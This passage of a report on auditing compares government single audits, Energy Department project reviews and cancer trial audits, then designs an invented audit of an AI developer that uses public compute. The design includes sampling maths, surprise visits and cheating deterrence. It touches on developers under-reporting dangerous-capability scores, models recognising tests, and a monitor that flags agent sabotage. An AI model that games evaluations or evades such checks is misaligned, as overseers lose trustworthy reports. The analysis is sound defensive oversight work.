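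An older review is also evidence against blaming the hiring arrangement alone. In GAO's *Single Audit Act* (1989), 35 of the 40 audits by private accountants met the standards for testing controls and compliance. But GAO's review was smaller than the later one and may have applied a different test, so the two results don't show that quality fell between 1989 and 2004.

Low fees are another plausible cause, though the 2007 report has no data on them. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of the hiring arrangement, because an organisation that sees the audit as a formality may choose the cheapest bidder, who then has to skip tests to save time. A funder could also choose on price, so changing who hires the auditor wouldn't be enough unless somebody also paid for the necessary hours.

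The best evidence that it matters how auditors are hired comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the environmental regulator there. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy. The auditors in this group reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

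The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors. Measuring pollution is also simpler than checking whether a university complies with federal rules or an AI developer follows its safety framework. Still, the experiment is good evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can produce false reports on a large scale, and that the problem can be fixed. For single audits, the hiring arrangement probably explains some of the unreported findings and a smaller part of the missing tests. Inexperience, weak guidance and the lack of penalties seem to explain more of the rest.

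### Project reviews at the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy's Office of Science pays for particle accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers, some of which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A senior official has to approve each project's move from one stage to the next. Before the main approvals, and at intervals during construction, the office sends in an independent panel to review the project. Physicists often call these visits "Lehman reviews" after Daniel Lehman, who ran them for many years. The department used the same kind of review for its Exascale Computing Project, which prepared software and hardware for a new generation of supercomputers.

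The review starts with a charge, a short list of questions from the officials responsible for the programme. The questions typically ask whether:

- the design will meet its technical goals;
- the cost and schedule are realistic, with enough money in reserve;
- the managers are up to the job;
- the project is handling safety properly;
- the team has dealt with the last panel's recommendations.

The charge gives the panel a clear job, but a panel might not closely examine a problem that nobody asked about. A final question inviting any other serious concerns would help.

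The department chooses the reviewers, many of whom are scientists, engineers and project managers from other laboratories. They must be independent of the project and declare any ties to it. The panel divides into subcommittees for technical areas, cost and schedule, management, and safety. Over about three days, the reviewers hear presentations, question staff in smaller groups, look at the site and draft their conclusions. On the last day, they present these to the project team and the department in a closing session. They separate findings of fact, comments and recommendations. The project must act on the recommendations, and the next panel checks whether it did.

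It helps to have all these people in one place. In an invented example, a laboratory building a supercomputer has $240 million of work left and $24 million in reserve, or 10%. The technical subcommittee learns that the processors will arrive six months late. The cost subcommittee knows that keeping the project team on costs $3 million a month, so the delay would use up $18 million of the reserve and leave only 2.5%. The management subcommittee then asks why the director still described the reserve as adequate in the latest report. A scientist looking only at the processors, or an accountant looking only at past invoices, could easily have missed this.

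The panel could recommend that the laboratory produce a new schedule within 60 days and test the software on an older machine while it waits. The next panel could easily check whether the laboratory had done both, whereas a recommendation to "improve communication with the supplier" would be much harder to check.

These reviews have their own conflicts of interest. Few people know how to build an accelerator or a very large computer, so the reviewers often know the people they are reviewing. A reviewer may expect somebody from the project to sit on the panel that examines her own laboratory next year. This could make her lenient, although a specialist with a reputation to protect may not want to approve a project that fails a year later. Three days is a short time to examine a complicated project, so the panel relies heavily on what the team has prepared. The panel doesn't check a sample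 of payslips or invoices, so it can't replace a financial audit.

Project results under the reviews are encouraging, but they don't show how much the reviews contributed. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reported in 1999 that the department's construction and clean-up projects cost about 50% more than comparable projects elsewhere. In 2008, Congress's auditors reported that the Office of Science had kept most of its projects within budget and on schedule. The following year, they removed the office from their list of high-risk programmes but kept the department's nuclear weapons and environmental clean-up work on it.

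The Office of Science may have done better because its reviews caught problems early. But it also had experienced managers, and cleaning up decades of radioactive waste may be harder to predict than building a supercomputer. A project can also stay within budget by lowering its technical goals, so a fair test would check each project's technical results, cost and completion date against its original plan.

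## Site audits of publicly funded cancer trials

A hospital that joins a US government cancer trial has to let auditors compare the data it submitted with its patients' medical records. In the same audit, they check that patients agreed to take part, that an ethics board approved the trial and that the pharmacy can account for the drugs. A Department of Energy panel similarly reviews a project's design and budget in one visit, using separate subcommittees.

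The National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the National Institutes of Health, has required on-site monitoring since 1982. It leaves most of the work to the research networks that run the trials. NCI staff set the rules, review the reports and sometimes send an observer, who writes a separate report. The weakness of this arrangement is that a network needs patients from the hospitals it audits, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Leniency is riskier when an NCI observer might attend.

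### How an audit works

Under the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Guidelines for Auditing Clinical Trials* (2025), a hospital normally has its first audit within 18 months of enrolling its first patient and further audits at least every 36 months. The network must schedule the audit at least six weeks ahead. Four to six weeks ahead, it tells the hospital which trials and patients it has chosen. NRG Oncology (2025), one of the networks, gives two to four months' notice of a visit.

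The hospital needs some of this time to gather records, but it could also use it to fill gaps in them. If the hospital has enrolled enough people, networks therefore add at least one patient whose name it learns only the day before the audit or on the day itself. The auditors may check only that this patient consented and was eligible, but this is still useful because the hospital hasn't had weeks to find a missing signature.

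Audits were historically done on site, but the National Cancer Institute (NCI) now lets trial networks conduct them remotely. Because of limitations in the computer systems, remote audits don't include patients whose records are chosen without advance notice to the site. NRG Oncology, one of the networks, prefers to visit, partly because hospital staff learn more from auditors they meet in person.

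The auditors review at least four trials, if the hospital has that many, and at least 10% of the patients it has enrolled since the last audit, rounded up. The team usually consists of the network's research and data staff and must include a physician or someone else who can judge medical questions. NRG Oncology also uses volunteers who are current or former members of the network. These volunteers know where mistakes tend to happen, but they may also know the people they are auditing, so the network has to check for conflicts of interest.

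The auditors give each of three parts its own rating: acceptable, acceptable but needing follow-up, or unacceptable.

| Part | What the auditors check | Examples of serious problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval and consent forms | The ethics board's approval, the wording of the form, and a log of who does which task | Enrolling a patient before the local board approves the trial; leaving the risks out of the form |
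| Drug accountability | Storage, security, prescriptions, and whether the stock matches the log | Losing track of where a drug went |
| Patient records | Signed consent, eligibility, treatment, side effects and changes in the tumour | Giving the wrong drug; claiming an improvement that nobody can verify |

Consent comes up twice because a hospital can have a properly worded form that a patient never signed, or a signed form that doesn't disclose a risk.

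A part of the audit is rated unacceptable if it has one critical problem (such as a missing patient signature), several major problems, or a minor mistake that recurs in most of the files. NCI concedes that it is hard to define an unacceptable finding precisely, so two teams could rate the same hospital differently. James Doroshow, who led the NCI division responsible for these trials, told a National Academies conference that a 10% sample was enough but that no standard existed for judging the error rates found in it.

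Suppose auditors visit a hospital with 42 new patients and review the full records of five. They find the ethics approvals in order. The patient records need follow-up because one patient received 15% too much of a drug. Drug accountability is unacceptable because the pharmacy's log lists 60 vials but the shelf holds 52, and nobody recorded the refrigerator's temperature in August. With three separate ratings, the auditors know which areas to revisit, whereas an overall grade of "fair" would have hidden the problems in the pharmacy.

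A hospital can still get an acceptable rating after a major problem if it fixed the problem before it knew about the audit, has a dated plan documenting the fix, and hasn't repeated the mistake. The auditors still report the problem. The rule is sensible because it gives hospitals a reason to look for their own errors.

The network sends NCI a preliminary report within one business day of finishing the audit and a final report within 70 days of the audit's start. If any part needs follow-up or is unacceptable, the hospital must write a corrective plan, and the network must submit that plan within another 45 days. A hospital that misses this deadline and a five-day grace period can't enrol new patients until NCI approves its plan. Auditors return within about a year to re-examine an unacceptable part. If that part fails twice in a row, the hospital goes on probation, and the network can eventually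 expel the hospital. A critical problem leads to suspension of the lead researcher, the hospital or both.

Stopping enrolment is a good penalty because it takes effect within weeks and protects later patients from the problem the auditors found. By contrast, Illinois can fine an AI developer for ignoring its safety framework only if the attorney general wins a lawsuit.

These audits are scientific only in a limited sense. The auditors check whether a tumour shrank as much as the hospital claimed, but they don't assess whether the trial's design could show that the drug works. Other experts judge the design before the trial begins, and an independent board reviews the interim results.

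### What one network found

Cancer and Leukemia Group B, a network that has since merged with others, published an early record of its audits. Weiss, Vogelzang and colleagues (1992), in *The scientific data audit system of the Cancer and Leukemia Group B*, describe 459 audits in three rounds, covering more than 2,300 patients. The auditors found two cases of scientific impropriety, or 0.4% of audits. Weiss and colleagues thought it more valuable that hospitals had become better at following the trial plans and administrative rules.

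Their better-known report, which the medical journal JAMA published in 1993, extends the record to nearly 700 audits. The results were similar. Problems with consent forms and ethics approval became less common over time, and the audits found very little misconduct.

Auditors found fewer problems over time, but a before-and-after record like this can't show that the audits were the reason. Hospitals were gaining experience with trials during the same years, and some of the weaker ones may have left the network. Staff may also have learned what auditors look for. A hospital that knows auditors always check signatures will get its signatures right, but its recording of side effects could stay the same or even get worse. A comparison with similar unaudited hospitals would have helped separate these explanations, but NCI required audits of all the hospitals.

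The record is weaker still as evidence about misconduct, because it includes only the cases that auditors caught. Auditors reviewed about five patients per audit, and NCI warns that deliberate fraud may be very difficult to detect. The true rate of misconduct could be several times 0.4%. The record does establish that a network can audit all its hospitals repeatedly for about a decade and find many ordinary mistakes for them to correct.

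### The falsified data at St Luc Hospital

The best-known fraud in these trials occurred in a different network, the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), based at the University of Pittsburgh. Its B-06 trial provided evidence that many women with early breast cancer could have a lump removed and then radiotherapy, instead of losing the whole breast.

Roger Poisson, a surgeon at St Luc Hospital in Montreal, contributed many patients to NSABP's trials. Time's *Breast Cancer* reports that from 1977 to 1990 he falsified data on scores of patients to enrol as many as possible. He kept two sets of medical files, labelled "true" and "false". His office submitted progress reports on one woman two years after her death. Poisson told Time that the irregularities were "very minor" and that an employee had sent those reports without his knowledge.

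The fraud began to come to light in June 1990, when NSABP staff noticed a discrepancy in a single number on a document from St Luc, according to The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer research. They were puzzled but not alarmed. In September, one of them audited the hospital's records and found more discrepancies, as well as irregular consent forms.

A check at headquarters therefore provided the first clue, and the visit showed that it wasn't an isolated error. A routine visit might have missed the fraud, because an auditor who saw only a "false" file could have found that it matched the data St Luc had submitted. Comparing copies with original records works only if the auditor has a way to check that the originals are genuine, such as asking the laboratory for its own copy of a result.

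The public learned of the falsified data in March 1994, when the Chicago Tribune reported it. Staff had noticed the discrepancy nearly four years earlier, and NCI had known for just over three years. NSABP told NCI about its findings in February 1991, according to University Times, the University of Pittsburgh's newspaper. In February 1993, the NIH Office of Research Integrity concluded that B-06 and 13 other NSABP studies contained data that Poisson had falsified, The Cancer Letter (1994) reports.

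Keeping quiet was defensible at first, because an accusation can ruin an innocent surgeon. That reason no longer applied after the official finding in February 1993. NSABP was slow to publish a reanalysis without the false data, but it could have published a short warning in the meantime. Women and their surgeons were using the trial's results to choose an operation, and they had no way of knowing that anyone doubted the data.

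NCI also discovered in March 1994 that NSABP had stopped auditing, according to the Cancer History Project (1994). Bernard Fisher, who chaired NSABP, blamed its backlog on a lack of money and the extra work from a large prevention trial that began in 1992, The Cancer Letter reports. His explanation is believable and worrying, since any busy organisation will be tempted to postpone its audits. NCI now checks every year whether each hospital has had the audits it should.

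Fisher resigned at NCI's demand. NIH databases then labelled some of his papers "scientific misconduct", as The Cancer Letter's *Added indignity* (2019) describes, even though his own staff had found and reported the fraud. The Office of Research Integrity later made no finding of misconduct against him. Fisher's group deserved criticism for the delay, but people running other trial networks may conclude that it is safer not to look for fraud. A funder can avoid giving that impression by penalising late disclosure and stating clearly that it won't penalise finding fraud.

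St Luc forced Poisson to retire. In May 1995, the US government sued the hospital for $518,175, the cost of investigating the false data and removing it from the study, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Sues Canadian Hospital for $500,000 for Breast Cancer Research Fraud* (1995).

NCI tightened its rules for audits and for reporting fraud. The Eastern Cooperative Oncology Group, a network that had completed 447 audits between January 1989 and June 1993, began faxing its audit reports to NCI within 24 hours, according to ACCC's *The Eastern Cooperative Oncology Group*. Under the current rules, auditors must tell NCI immediately if they suspect that someone has faked data, even without proof.

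The evidence still supported the trial's conclusion in favor of removing only the lump. About half a dozen of the falsified cases were in B-06, which had more than 2,100 patients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lumpectomy Effectiveness Reaffirmed by 3 Studies*. NSABP audited St Luc and other hospitals and published results from an average of 12 years of follow-up in *Reanalysis and results after 12 years of follow up*. *The National Cancer Institute audit*, by Abrams, Kaplan and colleagues, describes NCI's own audit.

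The Cancer Letter (1994) reports that an NCI audit of NSABP trials that year found no evidence of further fraud, although NCI suspended two universities from enrolling patients because of missing data. However, University Times reports that falsified data from other institutions turned up after the St Luc story broke.

Serious audit findings can also fail to reach the people who read the research. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, examined 57 trials in which inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, had found significant problems between 1998 and 2013, including falsified data in 22 trials. Only 4% of the publications from the 57 trials mentioned the problems, according to The Scientist's *Clinic Trial Problems Kept Mum*.

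### Experiments on the visits themselves

Site visits are expensive, so several groups of researchers have tested how much the visits achieve. They studied monitoring, which continues throughout a trial, rather than auditing, which examines a sample of patients at one point in time. The visits are similar, though, because both involve somebody travelling to a hospital and comparing records.

The START trial, which tested when people with HIV should begin treatment, also randomly assigned 99 of its clinics to a yearly monitoring visit and 97 to no visits. All 196 had central checks and checks by local staff. In *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, Wyman Engen and colleagues (2020) report at least one serious problem for 6.4% of participants at the visited clinics and 3.8% at the others. The rate was probably higher at the visited clinics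 because the visitors found problems that went unnoticed elsewhere. Problems with consent were the most common, and nobody found faked data.

The visits cost more than $2 million. If the visited clinics would otherwise have reported problems at the same 3.8% rate as the others, the visits found about 55 additional participants with a problem, at roughly $36,000 each. Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits were of limited value to the trial.

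A German study called ADAMON compared frequent visits with fewer visits that concentrated on each trial's main risks. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, randomly assigned 213 hospitals and other sites from 11 trials to one approach or the other. Independent auditors then counted the patients with at least one major problem. This is a better test than START's, because the same kind of audit measured the remaining problems in both groups.

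The lighter approach was "not inferior", meaning its results were not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set in advance. The intensive approach required about twice as many visits and 2.7 times as many hours on site. Brosteanu and colleagues observe that monitors who spent their time checking individual entries against medical records often overlooked systematic faults in how a hospital ran the trial. OPTIMON, a French study, compared similar approaches, and a later Cochrane review that combined its results with ADAMON's found little difference between the approaches.

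If monitors can't visit every hospital often, they need a good way to choose which ones to visit. TEMPER, a non-randomised study, tested whether warning signs in a trial's central data identified the hospitals with the most problems. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, matched 42 hospitals that had set off warnings in three cancer trials with 42 that had not, and visited both members of each pair within four weeks.

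Visitors found a new major or critical problem at 88% of the flagged hospitals and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Stenning and colleagues excluded problems with asking patients to consent again after the trial information changed, the figures were 86% and 60%, so the warnings were somewhat useful for finding other kinds of problem. But the central checks still missed many problems, since visitors found one at 60% of the hospitals whose central data looked fine.

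*Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015) reports better results from statistical checks in a large international trial. A senior monitor found problems at 11 of the 12 sites flagged by the checks, but at only two of nine others that local teams had suspected. Many of the findings were minor signs of sloppy practice. The results are encouraging but far from conclusive, since they come from 21 sites in a single trial.

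None of these studies showed that violations had changed a trial's conclusions, but this is only modest reassurance because ADAMON and TEMPER counted problems without recalculating the trials' results. The effect of an error also depends on whether it is equally common in both treatment groups. If hospitals wrongly record 2% of patients as improved in both groups, the comparison between them barely changes, but if they do so only for patients on the new drug, a useless treatment could look slightly effective.

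The experiments also provide little evidence about fraud, which is so rare that there may be no cases among 196 clinics. Nor did they measure how people behave when they are sure no one will check, because every site was under some form of supervision.

### What would carry over to AI developers

Comparing published claims with original records would also work well in audits of AI developers. If a developer reports that a model scored 31% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, an auditor should trace the figure back to the model's raw answers, the code that graded them and the version of the model that gave them. She should also pick test runs from the computer logs and check whether the report includes them.

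The second check is harder at an AI developer than at a hospital. Every patient in a cancer trial receives a study number on enrolment, so the hospital can't easily leave out one who did badly. A developer, however, could run a test five times and report only the lowest score. As one remedy, the developer could send the auditor a numbered entry for each important test before running it, and account for every number later.

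An AI auditor would also have fewer outside records to check against the developer's own. Laboratories, pharmacies and insurers often keep their own records of parts of a patient's history, whereas a developer's engineers create nearly all the evidence about how they tested a model. Cloud bills are an exception, but they show only how long a test ran, not its results.

Separate ratings would be easy to adopt. After one visit, auditors could rate a developer's approvals and paperwork, its use of compute, and the evidence from its safety tests. If the raw answers from those tests contradicted a published score, the developer would receive an unacceptable rating for its tests, even if its paperwork was perfect. The auditors could then return to re-examine only the tests.

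The comparison has limits, because cancer auditors know in advance what the hospital should have done. The trial's written protocol specifies who can take part, how much of the drug they receive and when doctors must measure the tumour. Hospitals in the same trial also submit the same kinds of data, so an unusual hospital stands out. AI developers use different tests and change them between models, sometimes for good reasons, such as a model having learned to recognise the old test, so an auditor can't treat every change as a violation. There are also too few leading developers for her to make much use of the statistical comparisons that helped Knott and colleagues.

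NCI relies heavily on records partly because nobody can repeat most cancer trials. AI auditors have an advantage here because many AI tests take only hours or days. If the developer has kept the exact version of the model, an auditor can rerun the test and check whether the score is the same.

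## Designing an audit with scientific and compliance teams

Rerunning a safety test can show whether a developer's score is right, but not whether the developer kept the terms on which it received the computing power. A public funder would want to check both. Suppose that Marlow, an invented AI developer, receives 3 million GPU-hours a year for two years on a public supercomputer, and accepts four terms in return:

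- **Milestone:** By the end of month 12, Marlow will train a monitor (a model that reads what AI agents do and flags sabotage), test it on 1,000 planted acts of sabotage, and report the result. The target is to catch 90% of them.
- **Warning:** Marlow will tell the funder within 30 days if a target looks out of reach.
- **Security:** Marlow will keep the trained models in restricted storage, update the list of people with access every month, and report break-ins within 72 hours.
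- **Cap:** Marlow may use up to 5% of the hours for other work, including its products.

The funder chooses and pays the auditors, since pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly under a similar arrangement. The agreement also gives the auditors access to Marlow's own systems, because audit rights like those of the British funder UKRI may cover only the university that hosts the machine.

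### Marlow's audit plan

| Term | Who checks | Records | Interviews | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Scientists | Saved monitor, training code, raw test outputs, numbered list of all test runs | Researchers who built and tested the monitor | Skipping promised work or misreporting it; a low score is not a breach |
| Warning | Compliance auditors | Progress notes, emails to the funder | Project manager | Telling the funder late |
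| Security | Compliance auditors, including a security specialist | Access lists, login records, incident reports | System administrators | Access by someone not on the list, or a late incident report |
| Cap | Both | Host's usage log, Marlow's job register, research proposals, code | Owners of sampled jobs | Using more than 5% of the hours for other work |

Both teams check the cap because a meter shows how many hours a job used but not what the job was for. Marlow and the funder therefore define what counts as safety research before the first job starts, and agree on how to count training that also serves a product. OpenAI's 20% pledge lacked such definitions.

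| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the first job | Marlow and the funder agree the definitions, a list of trade secrets and the members of an appeal panel |
| End of each month | Marlow sends the host a hash of its job register, which gives each job's purpose |
| Two random dates a year | Two auditors visit with 48 hours' notice |
| Six weeks before the main visit | The funder announces the date |
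| Day before the main visit | A public random number picks the jobs to check |
| Main visit, after month 12 | Both teams spend five days on site |
| 30 days after the visit | Each team sends Marlow a draft report |
| 60 days after | Marlow's deadline for correcting facts |
| 75 days after | The funder publishes both reports |
| 120 days after | Marlow's deadline for a corrective plan |

The scientists rate each research claim as supported, partly supported or unsupported. The compliance auditors rate each term as met, partly met, not met or impossible to determine. Marlow can request redactions only for trade secrets on the agreed list, and the appeal panel settles disputes. Without these limits, Marlow could remove most of the key evidence from the reports, as Anthropic did with METR's November study.

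Both teams keep a file showing every check they made, because the lack of such records was the main reason reviewers rejected US single audits. The plan would provide roughly moderate assurance, level 2 on Brundage and colleagues' proposed scale, so a well-organised deception might succeed.

### One team or two

The funder could organise the work in three ways. The staffing figures are invented.

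| | One combined team | Two separate audits | One visit by two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 6 | 4 scientists, then 4 compliance auditors | 3 scientists, 3 compliance auditors and a lead |
| Time on site | 5 days | 5 days each, some months apart | 5 days |
| Auditor-days | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| Reports | One | Two | Two |
| Who connects the findings? | The team | The funder, afterwards | The lead, during the visit |

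The best reason to keep scientists out of compliance work is candour, and the argument for this has three premises:

- *Researchers know things that the records leave out.* This is true, as Kahn's interviews about OpenAI's 20% pledge showed.
- *They will say less if an admission could cost their employer its grant.* This is probably true, since Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity. But there seems to be no experiment on whether separate reports make staff more open, and an engineer may fear her own manager more than she fears the funder.
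- *A combined team can't ignore what it hears.* An auditor who learns over coffee that someone mislabelled a job will look for it in the log. But if scientists had to keep this to themselves, the funder would be paying experts to stay silent about a breach.

The argument is therefore good enough to justify protecting honest doubts and accounts of failed experiments. It doesn't justify hiding the misuse of compute.

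Different expertise is a weaker reason to separate the teams, because specialists in different fields can still travel together, as they do on US Department of Energy project reviews. The audit needs both kinds of people. Judging whether the monitor's test was fair takes someone who has built similar systems, testing access records takes someone trained in audit evidence, and few people can do both. For the same reason, neither group should sign the other's conclusions.

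The main argument against two separate audits is that the auditors could miss links between findings. For example, the compliance auditors might see a job called "monitor training 14" with the right number of hours. The scientists might find 40,000 customer-service chats in the monitor's data folder, which seem useless for teaching it to detect sabotage. Neither fact proves much alone, but together they suggest that Marlow was training a product. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it.

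The argument holds only if auditors must combine their evidence to find some breaches, and separate teams won't do so. The funder could combine the evidence by reading both reports, as in Horizon Europe, but the scientists might leave the chats out of theirs because they didn't know about the job's label. By the time the funder asked, Marlow might have deleted the folder.

Separate audits also take more work, because Marlow has to run background checks, brief the auditors and free up its staff twice. In the invented example, separate audits take 40 auditor-days instead of 35 for a joint visit, which isn't a decisive difference. But each audit can happen when it's most useful. Scientists could visit while Marlow still has time to fix an experiment, and compliance auditors could visit after the year's records are complete.

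It is less clear that separate audits put secrets at greater risk. Marlow has to open its systems twice and to more people, but the risk also depends on what each person can see. Brundage and colleagues mention "clean teams", who see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict, and audits in which each auditor sees only part of the operation. All six members of a combined team might see both the model weights and the security plans. With two teams, only the scientists need to see the weights and only the security specialist needs to see the plans.

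For Marlow, one visit by two teams is the best choice. It keeps most of the benefits of candour and lets someone connect the findings while the evidence is still available. A combined team of two or three people would be more sensible for a small grant. If the funder suspects fraud, separate investigators should take over, since the scientists may work alongside the suspects every day.

### What the teams may tell each other

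The lead belongs to neither team, works for the funder, and answers for the whole audit. She decides what may pass between the teams.

| Passes the same day | Passes only if the lead agrees | Stays with the team |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of jobs whose code or data don't fit their declared purpose | What someone said about a possible breach, without the name | Names of staff who expressed doubts |
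| Signs of invented or deleted data | Draft scientific ratings | Details of how the models work |
| An open security hole | Confidential reasons for an unusual pattern of hours | Private accounts of experiments that failed honestly |
| Sampled records that Marlow didn't produce | | |

The lead has one working day to decide, and she logs each decision and the reason for it. Once both reports are final, Marlow can read the log with names removed. Marlow can complain about a decision but not block it. Interviewers explain these rules before asking any questions, because a promise of confidentiality with hidden exceptions would be worse than no promise.

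The compliance team normally receives a job number rather than an engineer's remark, and has to prove any breach from the records. Asking Marlow to confirm the remark could expose the source, so the auditors don't, although Apollo may have to ask OpenAI for this kind of confirmation. If only two engineers knew about a job, Marlow could still work out the source from the job number. The lead can reduce this risk by requesting records for ten other jobs at the same time.

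### How many jobs to check

Marlow ran 400 jobs in its first year. To work out how many of them the auditors should check, they can use a formula published by IAEA (1982), the International Atomic Energy Agency, for inspections of nuclear sites:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of jobs, D is the number with a false purpose in the register, and β is the chance of missing all the false ones that the auditors are willing to accept. If 8 jobs are false and the auditors want a 90% chance of picking at least one, they need to check about:

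400 × (1 − 0.1^(1/8)) = 100

A sample of one job in four has a 75% chance of missing any given false job, so the chance that it misses all eight is roughly 0.75⁸, or 10%. Krieger and Burr point out in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that this formula is an approximation, but it works well here. It gives about a 90% chance of picking at least one false job, and the exact chance is 90.2%.

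| False jobs among the 400 | Chance that 100 checks include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 16 | 99% |

The sample works well for exposing a widespread practice but poorly for finding a single false job. If only one of the 400 jobs were false, the auditors would have to check 360 of them to have a 90% chance of finding it.

Marlow can't improve its odds by spreading the false jobs across projects if the auditors check a quarter of the jobs in each. With five false jobs in one project and three in another, the auditors would have about a 24% chance of missing all five and a 42% chance of missing all three, so their chance of missing all eight would still be 10%. IAEA proves this for any division of the false items.

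The formula works best when jobs are similar in size. Marlow's jobs range from 50 to 400,000 GPU-hours, so a single false job could matter more than dozens of others. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines a similar problem at nuclear sites, modeling an operator who takes all the material from as few containers as possible.

The auditors can deal with this by sampling GPU-hours instead of jobs. They number all 3 million GPU-hours, draw numbers at random, and check the job that contains each drawn hour. The largest job then has a 13% chance of coming up on each draw. Financial auditors sample dollars in the same way and call the method monetary unit sampling. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026) includes example documentation for this method and advises auditors to consult a specialist when the statistics become complex.

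If 5% of the hours are false, each draw has a 95% chance of missing them. The chance that every draw misses falls just below 10% after 45 draws. A common shortcut, 2.3 divided by 5%, gives 46. If the auditors make about 46 draws and find nothing wrong, they can be 90% confident that less than 5% of the hours are false.

That is enough to check the cap only if Marlow declared no other work. If it declared that 3% of the hours went to other work, a hidden 2% would bring it to the limit, and the auditors would need 114 draws.

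These calculations assume, among other things, that the register is complete and that nobody can influence the draw or change the register afterwards. The auditors can check the first assumption against the host's usage log. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way to guarantee the second. The company first submits hashes of its records to independent servers. A public service that produces a new random number every few seconds then determines which records the company must reveal, so neither the company nor the auditors can choose the sample.

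A developer could cheat by preparing several versions of the register, for example with the jobs in different orders, and showing the auditors only the version whose sample contained no false jobs. If Marlow secretly prepared five versions, its chance of escaping detection would rise from 10% to 40%. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having the servers accept only one submission under each name. Marlow's host could likewise accept only one register for each month.

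The most important assumption is that auditors will recognise a false record when they check it. The inspectors in the alleged Super Micro scheme could have picked a dummy server at random, read a convincing serial number and moved on. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, calls this "nonsampling risk", because an auditor can miss a misstatement even after checking every transaction.

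*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which is about searching satellites for warheads, gives an approximate formula for the chance of finding nothing:

(1 − κf)^D

Here f is the share of items the inspectors sample and κ is the chance that they recognise a violation when they examine one. If Marlow's auditors recognise half the false jobs they examine, their chance of finding at least one of the eight drops from 90% to 66%.

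The 66% figure may still be too high, because the formula is valid only if the checks are independent. If Marlow used the same convincing cover story for all eight jobs, the auditors might believe it for every job or for none. If they had a 50% chance of seeing through it, their chance of detection would be half of 90%, or 45%. More checks would barely help, but better scientists might, because they could tell that a job's data didn't suit its stated purpose.

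The auditors should also check a few jobs that look suspicious. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, similarly calls for auditors to consider which accounts are more likely to contain errors. Results for the suspicious jobs should be reported separately from the random sample, because including them would exaggerate the error rate.

### When to visit

The main visit is announced because the scientists need several days with the right researchers. This gives staff time to tidy up, though the monthly hashes make it hard to rewrite the register. The bigger problem is that staff can hide poor daily habits, such as letting former employees keep access to the models, by correcting them before the auditors arrive.

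The two short-notice visits are meant to catch this. If Marlow let its access rules slip for three months of the year, one randomly timed visit would have a 25% chance of falling within that period, and with two visits there would be a 44% chance that at least one did. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the IAEA also combines scheduled, randomly timed and short-notice inspections. The IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material.

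Auditors can also make short-notice requests without travelling. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring chip owners to send in randomly chosen chips, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours, to show that the chips haven't left the country. Marlow's auditors could similarly ask for the code and data from five random jobs within 48 hours, which would leave little time to invent a convincing research project.

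A for-cause visit needs a specific reason, such as a whistleblower's report, a security incident, or a gap between the host's log and Marlow's register. The chemical weapons regime already allows a country to request a surprise "challenge inspection" if it suspects a violation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the same for data centres suspected of exceeding limits on compute. The funder should record its suspicion before the visit and limit the auditors to related matters. Otherwise it could use weak suspicions to search everything Marlow owns.

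The visit should include Marlow's own servers if the funder suspects that a product model came from the grant. Inspecting only the supercomputer would repeat a mistake of the IAEA's early inspections, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as focusing heavily on individual facilities. That focus contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

Even frequent visits can't replace the monthly records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspections as usable now but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

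### Whether cheating would pay

Suppose Marlow secretly goes over the cap by 150,000 GPU-hours to train a product. At an invented price of $2 an hour, it gains $300,000. The auditors have a 45% chance of detecting this in a given year, and Marlow cares only about its average profit.

If Marlow keeps the $300,000 even when the auditors catch it, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

0.45 × penalty > gain

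The penalty must therefore exceed about 2.2 times the gain, or $667,000. If Marlow has to return the $300,000 first, it profits only in the 55% of cases where the auditors miss the breach. The extra penalty must then exceed about 1.2 times the gain (0.55 ÷ 0.45), or $367,000. Marlow would pay about $667,000 in total if caught under either rule.

Karamuk and colleagues make the second calculation, which assumes that a cheat who is caught gains nothing. They find that the penalty must be at least 9 times the gain if the chance of detection is 10%, and 19 times if it is 5%. Small samples can therefore deter cheating only if the penalties are very large.

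The price of the hours may also be a poor measure of the gain. The hours could be worth several million dollars if they let Marlow release its product a month early. At a 45% chance of detection, even Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would deter only gains below $450,000, assuming the developer kept the gain even if caught. If the funder imposed the penalty for only half of the violations it detected, the minimum penalty needed for deterrence would double to 4.4 times the gain.

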